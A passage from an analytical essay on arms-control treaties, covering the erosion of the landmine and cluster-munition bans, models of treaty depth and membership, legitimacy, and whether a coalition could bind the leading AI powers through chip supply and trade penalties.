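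The United States announced transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in November and December 2024. President Biden's June 2022 policy had ruled out exporting such mines, and had also ruled out helping anyone outside Korea do what the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits. Ukraine was a party to the treaty, so the United States was helping it break its obligations. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) describes mine survivors protesting at the parties' review conference in Cambodia, which opened five days after the first announcement. The administration called the transfers a "limited exception", according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The phrase suggests that the administration felt some stigma, but this did not stop the shipment.

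Since then American policy has moved further from both treaties. The Trump administration dropped the limits on mines in 2025. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that researchers found images indicating that American aircraft may have scattered antivehicle mines in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. The Mine Ban Treaty allows antivehicle mines, but these belong to the Gator system, which normally scatters antipersonnel mines as well, the kind of mixture that Clinton had tried to protect in Oslo.

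In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International (2026). The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. The order from the United States, which like Israel has not joined the ban treaty, therefore brought Israel back into production. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress about a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. The Monitor could not verify allegations that Israel, the United States or both used cluster munitions in Iran in 2026.

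### Whether the treaties caused the restraint

Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) is the fullest defense of the idea that a treaty can change states that do not join it. Bower, a political scientist, studied how non-parties to the mine ban and the statute of the International Criminal Court acted and how they explained their actions. The United States, China and Russia joined neither treaty. He found that states outside the mine ban, including the United States, had moved toward its standard in their conduct and increasingly accepted its humanitarian aims when defending their policies. His evidence predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, so it covers a period in which few of these states had much need for mines.

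Richard Price's essay *Emerging Customary Norms and Anti-Personnel Landmines* (2004) examined whether the ban was becoming customary law and treated it as a custom still forming. Support for the General Assembly's resolution on the treaty grew from 142 votes in 1997, with none against and 18 abstentions, to 173 in 2024, with 1 against and 14 abstentions.

Those votes do not show that a customary ban binds the states outside the treaty that matter most. Thirteen states, including India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, abstained year after year, and in 2024 Russia cast the only vote against. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea told the General Assembly that they shared the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their security needs. Egypt and Iran also objected that states had negotiated it outside the UN. These governments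 describe their restraint as a choice instead of a legal duty, and many of them are states whose interests the rule specially affects. Russia and Myanmar are laying mines in large numbers, and a customary ban looks further off than when Price wrote.

Bower's claim is harder to test because nobody can observe what the outsiders would have done without the treaty. The American moratorium on exporting antipersonnel mines began in October 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused it, though the campaign that later produced the treaty may have helped. Public anger at the injuries mines caused could have led to both the treaty and the moratorium.

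Armies may also give up a weapon because it has stopped being useful. In January 2024 Lieutenant General Leonīds Kalniņš, the commander of Latvia's armed forces, said his country did not need antipersonnel mines because they added little to other barriers, worked poorly against mechanized infantry and heavily armed units, and would require troops to watch the minefields around the clock even in peacetime. He said other weapons could do the same job better. If American commanders thought the same, they would have stopped laying mines even without a ban.

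The kind of war also affects whether states use mines. In Afghanistan and Iraq, the United States was patrolling towns and roads, where its own mines would have endangered its soldiers and the people it wanted on its side. It had less reason to lay mines there than along a long front that an enemy was trying to cross. Russia and Ukraine are fighting along such a front, and both now use mines.

The most convincing evidence of stigma would be a state outside the treaty that wanted a weapon and still gave it up. The American limits on landmines in 2014 come close. That March, General Martin Dempsey, the country's most senior officer, told Congress that he considered landmines an important tool, and within months the White House restricted them. His objection makes it unlikely that the White House acted only because mines had lost military value. The treaty and its supporters seem to have given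 civilian leaders a reason to overrule some military advice when doing so had few drawbacks. In 2024, when the government thought that refusing Ukraine would do serious harm, the same pressure did not stop it from supplying mines.

### Arsenals, investors and opinion polls

The treaty banning nuclear weapons has been in force only since 2021, and the decisions its supporters hope to change take decades. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the total number of warheads fell from about 14,900 in early 2017 to about 12,200 in early 2025. The number fell mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled warheads they had already retired. Over the same period, China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads to about 600. ICAN, the campaign behind the treaty, estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on these weapons in 2024, 11 percent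 more than in 2023, as they renewed their missiles, submarines and aircraft.

The treaty's supporters can point to more change among investors. In January 2018, six months after the conference adopted the ban, the Dutch pension fund ABP said it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons, citing changes in society and internationally. Norway's state fund had begun excluding such companies more than a decade earlier, so not every such decision depended on the treaty. Divestment may also achieve little, because the companies earn their money from government contracts and other investors can buy the shares.

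Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons tested the effect on public opinion with survey experiments, which randomly assign people to read different arguments and compare their answers. In a nationally representative survey in Japan, about three-quarters of those who read no argument supported joining the treaty. Support was lower among people who read security arguments against joining or were told that other people disapproved, but neither group had a majority against joining. In a similar American experiment, published in 2022, messages against the treaty and information about other groups' views also reduced support.

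These experiments show that a government opposed to the ban can weaken public support for it, though in Japan it could not reverse that support. They measure only survey answers, which commit respondents to nothing, and few people vote on nuclear policy alone. Japan's government has stayed out of the treaty despite this support. Allied parliaments have achieved slightly more. The Dutch parliament, for example, pushed its government into the 2017 negotiations, but that government then voted against the text. So far the ban has affected people who do not control nuclear weapons more than those who do.

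### Leaving the bans under threat from Russia

No state had left the mine ban before 2025. On March 18 of that year the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, saying that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed two weeks later. The withdrawals of the three Baltic states took effect on December 27, 2025, Finland's on January 10, 2026, and Poland's on February 20. Every NATO member except the United States had been a party before these withdrawals, and 26 of the 32 members still are.

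The five governments had condemned Russia's mines in Ukraine and voted for the yearly UN resolution. Their commanders had said recently that they could do without the weapon. The Latvian assessment was 14 months old when the ministers spoke. Estonia's commander, Major General Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that his country did not need to leave the treaty at that time. The Finnish military had written in 2022 that it did not consider antipersonnel mines a critical capability. When Finland's prime minister announced the plan to withdraw, he said his country faced no immediate military threat.

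Either the governments judged the future danger differently from their officers, or they wanted to signal resolve to Russia and to their own voters. Both explanations would weaken the case for a durable stigma, since neither requires that the weapon had proved necessary. Poland now plans to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland intends to start making one million in 2028, according to The National. Polish officials have also spoken of exporting mines to allies.

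Leaving the Mine Ban Treaty did little damage to the reputations of the states that withdrew. The UN Secretary-General, the ICRC and at least 22 parties expressed concern. More than 80,000 people signed a petition, and 101 Nobel laureates warned about the growing danger from mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines nevertheless called the public reaction of other parties and key stakeholders "relatively muted". The departing states' closest partners were in NATO and the EU and also feared Russia.

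Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions ban on March 6, 2025, becoming the first state to withdraw from it, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). The other four had never joined it, so all five are now outside both bans. A Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) paper for the 2026 review conference lists Lithuania's exit among the treaty's growing challenges, along with slower accession and continued use by others.

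Ukraine could not lawfully leave the mine ban, because the treaty does not let a state withdraw during an armed conflict. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the end of its war with Russia. A law explaining the decision relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a state to suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that when it joined the mine ban, it was relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States had promised not to use force against it.

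The campaign answers that under Article 73 the rule on changed circumstances does not apply in wartime. That overstates Article 73, which only leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects treaties. The campaign's stronger argument is that the mine ban forbids mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and plainly covers war, so a party cannot claim that the treaty's drafters did not foresee an invasion.

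The Arms Control Association reports that when the parties met in December 2025, they declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Ukraine did not attend. Its forces have continued to use mines, some of them 3D-printed and dropped from drones, although Ukraine had told the other parties in its official April 2025 report that it had not produced any. Ukraine had not fully complied before the invasion either, having missed the 2010 deadline to destroy its old stock.

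Ukraine is the hardest case for supporters of the ban because it is defending itself against an army that uses antipersonnel mines. Russia has accepted only the CCW's amended mine protocol, which restricts these mines but does not ban them. Ukraine's government evidently decided that it could not accept the military disadvantage of complying alone. Russia, which never joined the ban, thus weakened it by laying mines and then by giving nearby parties a reason to want them back.

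But a threat from Russia does not always lead a state to withdraw. Norway borders Russia and remains a party, and was among the governments that criticized the withdrawals. Lebanon joined in the middle of a conflict, bringing membership back up to 162. Most other members have also stayed, though few face an armed non-party across a border.

### Which weapons outsiders will give up

Landmines had several features that made stigma more likely to work. Most armies thought them useful but not essential, and commanders could replace them with other weapons or barriers. Mines also had many visible victims, largely civilians, whom campaigners could bring to conferences and put in front of cameras. Because these features occurred together, the landmine case alone cannot show which of them mattered.

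Changes over time help to separate these factors. Landmines were still injuring thousands of civilians in 2024, as they had been in 2014, so the victims were no less visible when the United States, Finland and Poland changed course. These governments had come to see more military value in landmines, and that seems to have outweighed the other factors.

The availability of a substitute mattered most for cluster munitions. The Pentagon dropped its 2018 deadline when it did not have enough reliable replacements, and Biden turned to the older models when ordinary shells ran short. Sympathy for the victims had led both administrations to want better weapons, but neither was willing to go without in the meantime.

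Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. The states that own them believe that national survival may depend on them and see no substitute. None has been used in war since 1945, so most living victims are survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki or nuclear tests. Three weapons are too few to prove a rule, but they fit a pattern in which stigma can change a close decision and rarely reverses one that a government considers vital. Governments competing over frontier AI would probably regard limits on it as closer to limits on nuclear weapons, since they see AI as a source of military and economic power and have no substitute for it.

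## Speed, membership and legitimacy compared

If stigma rarely stops a state outside a treaty from using a weapon it considers vital, the treaty's effect depends heavily on which states join. Governments choosing a forum have to weigh membership against how long the talks will take and whether other states will regard the result as legitimate.

The table compares thirteen negotiations. The months run from the decision that started each one, or the nearest equivalent, to the adoption of the text. For the NPT, they run from the November 1965 resolution in which the General Assembly asked the Geneva committee to negotiate. The last column covers only China, Russia and the United States.

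| Treaty | Forum | Start | Adopted | Months | In force | Parties in late 2026 | Missing among China, Russia and the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partial test ban** | UN talks, then three powers | May 1955 | July 1963 | 98 | 1963 | 125 | China |
| **NPT** | Two powers, then General Assembly | Nov. 1965 | June 1968 | 31 | 1970 | 191 | None |
| **Chemical weapons ban** | Conference on Disarmament | 1980 | Sept. 1992 | About 150 | 1997 | 193 | None |
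| **Nuclear accident notification** | IAEA | May 1986 | Sept. 1986 | 4 | 1986 | More than 120 | None |
| **Comprehensive test ban** | Conference on Disarmament, then General Assembly | Jan. 1994 | Sept. 1996 | 32 | Not yet | 179 ratifications | All three |
| **Landmine ban** | Coalition | Oct. 1996 | Sept. 1997 | 11 | 1999 | 162 | All three |
| **Budapest cybercrime convention** | Council of Europe | 1997 | Nov. 2001 | About 50 | 2004 | 82 or 83 | China, Russia |
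| **Cluster munitions ban** | Coalition | Feb. 2007 | May 2008 | 15 | 2010 | 112 | All three |
| **Nuclear weapons ban** | General Assembly conference | Dec. 2016 | July 2017 | 7 | 2021 | 75 | All three |
| **Autonomous weapons** | CCW | Dec. 2016 | No treaty | About 120 so far | – | – | – |
| **Hanoi cybercrime convention** | General Assembly committee | Dec. 2019 | Dec. 2024 | 60 | Not yet | 3 ratifications | All three; China and Russia have signed |
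| **Pandemic Agreement** | WHO | Dec. 2021 | May 2025 | 41 | Not yet | Not open for signature | United States has left WHO |
| **Council of Europe AI convention** | Council of Europe | 2022 | May 2024 | About 25 | Not yet | 1 ratification (EU) | All three; the US has signed |

The coalition processes took 11 and 15 months, compared with 32 for the comprehensive test ban, 41 for the Pandemic Agreement and 60 for the Hanoi Convention. But states made the nuclear accident and nuclear weapons treaties even faster in UN bodies, so UN processes can also be fast.

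### Why the coalition figures flatter

Coalitions usually start after another forum has done years of work. The CCW's review conference had shown which governments wanted a landmine ban and what loopholes a restriction would leave. The Ottawa drafters could close one of them by deleting the word "primarily" from the CCW's definition of a mine. The Oslo Process later borrowed from Ottawa.

Counting from an earlier date makes the times considerably longer. The landmine ban took 59 months if the count begins in October 1992, when the United States stopped exporting the mines. The ban on cluster munitions took about four and a half years from the CCW's 2003 protocol on unexploded weapons, and the nuclear weapons ban took 52 months from the first humanitarian conference in Oslo. The Pandemic Agreement and the Hanoi Convention took roughly as long after their mandates.

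But counting earlier groundwork lengthens the other negotiations too. The Conference on Disarmament first set up a body on a test ban in 1982, and Russia was lobbying for a UN cybercrime treaty by 2010, so each of those treaties took about 14 years. Earlier groundwork therefore explains part of the coalitions' speed advantage, but a large gap remains.

Much of the remaining speed advantage of coalition processes comes from leaving out the states that were hardest to persuade. Cluster munitions are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because many of the same governments negotiated on them in two forums at about the same time. The Oslo Process produced a ban in 15 months, while the CCW talks, which included China, India, Russia and the United States, ran for 48 months and ended without an agreement. The comparison is imperfect because members of the Oslo coalition helped defeat the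 CCW text, which they considered too weak.

The table also includes only coalitions that completed a treaty. A government is unlikely to announce a conference and a deadline unless it already expects enough others to come, and no government has done this for autonomous weapons. UN bodies keep difficult subjects on their agendas for decades, as the Conference on Disarmament has done with fissile material, which makes them slower on average.

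The number of states in a negotiation is a poor predictor of its speed. Experts from 62 states wrote two nuclear accident conventions in four weeks, while three governments failed to agree on a test ban in 353 meetings. In most of the quick negotiations, the participants had already accepted the main point, or one of them gave up the demand that had divided them, as Khrushchev did in 1963.

### The case for a small, demanding treaty

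Adding members might also weaken a treaty's terms. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave an early version of this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had noticed that states mostly obey their treaties without being punished, and had concluded that enforcement mattered little. Downs and his co-authors replied that states may comply because their treaties require little of them, just as an orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes because it has chosen easier music.

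They measured a treaty's "depth" by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that requires little will have a good compliance record. To show why deeper treaties need more enforcement, they modeled two countries that each start with a 100 percent tariff and agree to equal cuts. As the cuts grow, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from complying, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. In their example, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

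If governments are unwilling to punish one another that severely, they could admit only states that will seldom want to cheat. The members could then set and enforce a higher standard, and the extra cooperation might outweigh what they lose by leaving others out. Downs and colleagues asked whether this trade-off was real and answered, "We do not know."

### Gilligan's answer

Two years later the same three scholars published a model in which states vote on a single policy for all members. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the model's result with eleven states ranked from cleanest to dirtiest. If all eleven join and decide by majority, they adopt the sixth state's preferred level. If only the five cleanest join, they adopt the third state's, which is much stricter. Gilligan argues that this result depends on requiring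 every member to accept the same level.

In his own model, each state chooses how much to pollute. State *i* has a preferred level *zᵢ* for itself and would like every other state to emit nothing. If *xᵢ* is its actual level, its welfare is

*Uᵢ = −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − Σ xⱼ²*

where the sum runs over all the other states. Without a treaty, each state emits its preferred amount. One state then proposes a treaty that can set a different limit for each member. The others accept if the offer is at least as good as waiting for another proposal, and the terms must also leave each member better off complying than cheating and being punished.

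Gilligan works through an example with five states. Four of them prefer a level of 1 and the fifth prefers 2.

| Pollution by | No treaty | Treaty among all five | Treaty without the fifth state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposing state** | 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| **Each of the three other low polluters** | 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| **Fifth state** | 2 | 1.34 | 2 |
| **Total** | 6 | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Including the reluctant state makes the others cut more. Its reduction from 2 to 1.34 benefits all of them, so the proposer can ask the three other low polluters for deeper cuts and they will still be willing to sign. Gilligan sees the same pattern in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, where countries had different levels and nobody worried that wide membership would weaken the terms.

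This is a proof about a model, not a test of real treaties. It also assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts. In the example, the fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, where it would benefit from the others' cuts without making any and its welfare would be −0.55 instead of −0.74. The unanimity rule removes that choice, which real governments usually have. Gilligan calls this a limitation.

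The argument still helps to explain the weapons treaties. Gilligan expects wide membership to make a treaty shallower when every party must meet the same level, and a ban sets that level at zero for all. The landmine ban kept its strict terms, and the main military powers stayed out. They joined the CCW's amended mine protocol because it required less of them. The NPT set two levels, one for five nuclear powers and one for everyone else, and has 191 parties.

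The Chemical Weapons Convention fits this pattern less well. It sets the same limit of zero for every party, includes inspections and has more parties than any other treaty in the table. The earlier agreement between Washington and Moscow had removed the main objections to a strict text.

### What the data show

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested for this dilemma in 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They coded whether each one had features such as numerical targets, monitoring or aid, and counted its ratifications up to 2006. They controlled for each agreement's subject and the number of years it had been open.

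| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific numerical targets** | −30% | Yes |
| **Monitoring** | +6% | No |
| **Enforcement** | +6% | No |
| **Procedure for settling disputes** | +29% | Yes |
| **Aid to all members** | +79% | Yes |
| **Aid to developing countries** | +648% | Yes |
| **Its own secretariat** | −34% | Yes |

Precise targets seem to deter states from joining, consistent with the trade-off, but monitoring and enforcement do not. Aid more than offset the effect of targets. The Montreal Protocol has targets, monitoring and enforcement, along with a fund for poorer countries, and 164 states had ratified it. Bernauer and his co-authors conclude that governments need not always weaken a treaty to attract members.

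Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge several limits to these findings. Many monitoring and enforcement clauses may be too weak to deter governments from joining, and the study's yes-or-no coding does not distinguish strong clauses from nominal ones. Negotiators who need poor countries to join are also more likely to offer aid, so the 648 percent figure should not be read as the effect of adding aid to an otherwise identical treaty. The study begins once a text exists, and governments may already have weakened the treaty or dropped the hardest subjects during negotiations.

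Another drawback of counting ratifications for arms control and AI treaties is that each state counts once, so a treaty that gains three small countries and loses the United States looks more successful. For most of the treaties in the table, which states join matters more than how many join.

Evidence from trade points the other way. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce and Eldredge studied the World Trade Organization and its predecessor until 1995, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. They estimated how much more members traded with each other than would otherwise be expected, and found that both bodies raised trade most when they had the fewest members. The effect shrank as others joined and eventually became statistically insignificant. They attribute the decline to consensus decision-making, which gave each new member a veto over new rules and, in different ways, over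 enforcement. The decline could have other causes, such as the kind of country that joined late, but their explanation fits what happened at the Conference on Disarmament as its membership grew.

A coalition may avoid some of this by settling its rules first and admitting others later. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that a large group of states faces a trade-off between breadth and depth when it writes its first agreement, because its members' preferences differ more, but they expect the trade-off to disappear in follow-up agreements. The mathematical study *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* shows that a coalition can start small and grow large, and that narrow agreements can be deep and last longer than broad ones. The Budapest Convention has grown in this way.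 The Council of Europe and four non-member states wrote it, and it now has more than 80 parties.

The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that more members mean weaker terms. The risk of weaker terms is greatest when one rule must apply to all, when every member has a veto, and when a state can benefit without joining. A treaty on frontier AI could avoid the first condition by giving the few countries where companies build such systems different duties from the rest.

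### Legitimacy from procedure and from results

States may obey a rule because they think the body that made it had the right to make it. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing mainly about the European Union, distinguished two sources of this right. A decision has input legitimacy if the people it governs had a real part in making it, and output legitimacy if it solves their problems. A decision can have either kind without the other, as when a closed meeting produces a good rule.

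Daniel Bodansky, an American scholar of international environmental law, asked in 1999 why legitimacy had become a problem for treaties. Traditionally, treaties were considered legitimate because each state had consented to every rule that bound it. Bodansky pointed out that consent explains less once treaty bodies can adopt new obligations by majority vote or rely on experts to set them. He also separated two questions that people often confuse: whether governments and the public accept an institution's authority, and whether they are right to.

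In 2006 the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a test of an institution's legitimacy. They asked whether democratic states continue to consent to the institution, and whether it avoids serious human rights violations, does better than any feasible alternative, pursues the goals it professes, and gives outsiders enough information to challenge it. They thought the consent of states was not enough, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states may have no real alternative to agreeing. The test covers both procedure and results, so an institution that invites everyone but achieves nothing cannot pass.

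### Equal voice against results

One argument for universal forums is that a nuclear test, a pandemic or a failure of a powerful AI system can harm countries that had no part in causing it, and those countries have a strong claim to help write the rules. An equal vote also lets poor states put subjects on the agenda that powerful ones would leave out, such as the duties toward victims of nuclear tests in the nuclear weapons ban. Governments also find it harder to dismiss a text as someone else's if they helped write it. Egypt and Iran still cite the landmine ban's origin outside the UN as a reason for staying out, and Russia used the grievances of countries excluded from drafting the Budapest Convention to win its vote in the General Assembly.

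Taking part in negotiations does not reliably lead a state to accept the result, though. India took part throughout the test-ban talks but refused to sign the treaty. France and China had little or no part in writing the NPT, yet joined it 24 years later. Security interests probably explain these decisions better than procedure does, and the complaints of Egypt and Iran may likewise be convenient additions to reasons they already had.

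Supporters of smaller groups reply that members of a universal forum working by consensus have equal seats but very unequal influence, because a single state that opposes action can block the others until it relents. In 1996, for example, India stopped the Conference on Disarmament from sending the UN even a procedural report. Supporters also argue that people who live among mines or downwind of nuclear tests gain nothing from a procedure that respects every government but produces no treaty. They add that equality among states is not equality among people, since India's vote counts for no more than Tuvalu's.

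A smaller group also takes little from the states it leaves out, because its treaty binds only those that consent, and the others can ignore it or join later. This argument is good when the members regulate only themselves, but weaker when they put pressure on outsiders, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by restricting trade in some chemicals with states that have not joined. The more a coalition burdens other countries, the more it owes them a say or at least a public justification.

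The argument from results is also stronger for landmines, where members benefit from their own compliance, than for nuclear testing.

### Three cases judged by both standards

Mine-affected countries and campaigners had more influence over the landmine ban than they would have had in Geneva, but only states that endorsed a total ban could vote in Oslo. Denying the others a vote seems defensible because the treaty placed no obligations on them. The ban has done well in getting its members to destroy their stocks and less well in protecting people in Myanmar or Ukraine. Five members also left when they felt threatened, so its output legitimacy (legitimacy based on results) is strongest in countries at peace.

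The NPT began with a much weaker claim to procedural legitimacy. Two governments wrote most of it and left the others little chance to change its core articles. Nearly every other state has since consented, and in 1995 the parties chose to extend the treaty indefinitely. By Scharpf's first standard, this later consent makes up for much of the initial weakness, although Buchanan and Keohane would ask how freely weaker states gave it.

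The NPT is easier to defend on its results, though these are harder to measure. It is reasonable to think that more than nine states would have nuclear weapons without it. The treaty does badly on the last of Buchanan and Keohane's questions, whether an institution pursues its stated goals. The United States and Russia, for example, let New START expire despite the disarmament duty in Article VI. A non-nuclear state can think the NPT worth keeping and still regard its terms as unjust.

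If input legitimacy means that those affected have a real influence on the outcome, the talks on autonomous weapons have less of it than their open membership suggests. Any party to the CCW can join the expert group, and no decision passes over a member's objection. But many UN members are outside the convention, and the consensus rule lets a few military powers set the limits of every text. The parties that wanted binding rules had to accept a mandate that does not guarantee any.

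The talks have also produced little in ten years. Their strongest defense is that the states that build the weapons would have agreed to any text that results, and the description and principles the experts adopted in September are a small start. Under Buchanan and Keohane's test, that defense holds only as long as no feasible alternative would do better. Whether talks under a General Assembly mandate would be such an alternative depends largely on whether Britain, France, Germany and Japan took part.

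## Whether a coalition could bind the leading AI powers

A coalition that limited frontier AI without the leading powers would gain much less from its restraint than the members of the landmine ban did, and would remain exposed to the mistakes of American and Chinese companies. If a developer in California lost control of a system that could attack computer networks, the harm could reach countries that had regulated their own companies strictly. Governments also value AI more than they valued mines.

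### Who has the computing power

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialized chips, so a country's share of those chips is a rough guide to what it could build. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives shares by location in *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, and shares by owner in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) totals the power AI data centers can draw.

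| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips by location, since 2022** | 72% | About 10% |
| **Chips by owner, end of 2025** | Over 70%, held by five companies | Just over 5% |
| **Data-center power, expected in 2030** | 73% | About 5% |

The figures for China are probably too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because so little information is public. The ownership estimate omits smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total. Even if China's share by location were 20 percent, the United States would have more than three times as much computing power. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, calls the American lead fragile because grid capacity, permits and local opposition are slowing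 construction.

### Barrett's theory of treaties that enforce themselves

*A Theory of International Cooperation*, by the economist Scott Barrett (1998), explains why some treaties attract nearly every country while others cannot keep even a handful. It starts from the fact that no court can make a sovereign state join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty lasts only if each member does better inside than it would by leaving.

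In his model each state either restrains itself or does not. If *z* states restrain themselves, each of them receives *−c + dz* and each of the others receives *bz*. Here *c* is the cost of restraint, *d* is the benefit of one state's restraint to each state that restrains itself, and *b* is its benefit to each state that does not. Suppose there are ten states, restraint costs 3.5, and one state's restraint is worth 1 to every state, itself included. A state that restrained itself alone would lose 3.5 and gain 1, so without a treaty none would do so. If all ten did, each would gain a net 6.5.

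| States that restrain themselves | Each of them receives | Each outsider receives | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| **4** | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| **5** | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| **10** | 6.5 | – | 65 |

A coalition of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop and the state that left would end with nothing. A coalition of five is not stable. If one member left, the other four would still gain by continuing, so the state that left would receive 4 instead of 1.5. A treaty of all ten is unstable for the same reason, since a state that left would receive 9 instead of 6.5. The other nine could threaten to abandon the treaty, but the threat would not be credible because each would lose 5.5 by carrying it out.

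The coalition of four achieves a total gain of 26 out of a possible 65. Raising the cost of restraint to 9.5 makes a treaty of all ten stable, because if one state left, the other nine would lose by continuing. However, the total gain is then only 5. This illustrates Barrett's general result that a treaty can keep every state in by its own terms only when there is little to gain from it.

Barrett also concluded that getting states to join is harder than getting them to comply. Some scholars had argued that states mostly keep their promises without being punished, and Downs and his colleagues had replied that deep treaties need strong enforcement. Barrett found that even if every party always complied, few states would join when the gains from cooperation were large. The remedy therefore has to give outsiders a reason to join. In the example, a penalty of more than 2.5 on every state outside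 the treaty makes joining the better choice, and all ten stay in. If outsiders believe the members would impose the penalty, the members never have to do so.

The model assumes identical states, which Barrett acknowledges is unrealistic. To bring it closer to frontier AI, suppose that restraint by either of two leading states is worth 4 to every state and costs that leader 6, while restraint by any of the other eight is worth 0.25 to every state and costs 0.5. If all ten restrain themselves, each state still receives a benefit of 10 before costs, with 8 coming from the two leaders and 2 from the other eight. A pact between the leaders would be stable, because if either stopped, the other would too, and both would lose their net gain of 2. A penalty above 2 would be enough to bring a leader into a treaty made by the eight. That is less than in the first example, but the weaker states would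 have to impose it on the stronger ones.

### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty with such a penalty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which barred members from trading chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant and industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer, with countries outside it. The treaty also set limits on the chemicals and tightened them over time, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Barrett points out that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases resembled it in several ways but had no comparable trade measure.

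The trade limits kept factories from moving to a country outside the treaty and exporting from there. They also became more costly for outsiders as membership grew, because fewer countries were left to trade with. A 1911 treaty on North Pacific fur seals had already used trade limits, banning imports of skins without proof of origin, according to slides published by Ferdi, a French foundation for development research.

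Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, because members must be willing to hurt themselves by cutting off trade and outsiders may see the restrictions as coercion. The Montreal Protocol had advantages on both counts. The United States and the main European producers were members, the restrictions covered a few chemicals, and manufacturers were developing replacements.

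Most of this would be reversed for frontier AI if the United States stayed out. Members would be refusing to buy from the largest producer, and their own hospitals, banks and software companies would lose services with few equivalents. The American government could reasonably doubt that members would keep up the refusal. The Montreal method would suit a coalition that included the United States much better. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* recommends agreements of this kind for narrow, crucial sectors, which describes advanced chips better than AI as a whole.

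Penalties can also bring in states that do not want the treaty at all. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued that a few powerful states can sometimes cooperate without the others and so remove the status quo that the others preferred. The others then join because staying out has become worse. He thought Mexico, for example, sought a trade deal with the United States partly because Canada already had one.

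In the ten-state example, a government that saw no danger in AI would gain nothing from any state's restraint, including its own. It would join only if the penalty exceeded the full cost of 3.5, and it would then be worse off than before the treaty. Persuading governments that the danger is real therefore lowers the penalty a coalition needs and makes the treaty easier to defend against the charge of coercion.

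### The chip supply

Several smaller countries control steps in making AI chips. The Netherlands' ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese companies supply much of the equipment and many of the chemicals, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix supply memory for AI systems (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario exercise, lists ASML's machines, memory and the final packaging of chips as the production bottlenecks.

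China's experience shows how much this can hurt. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. Without foreign memory chips, its output could be around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. Huawei's new data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

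But the controls have gaps. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.) Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers can generally rent computing power in other countries without breaking American rules. Nvidia's commercial interests also work against the controls, and by April 2026 it was preparing to sell the more advanced H200 to China.

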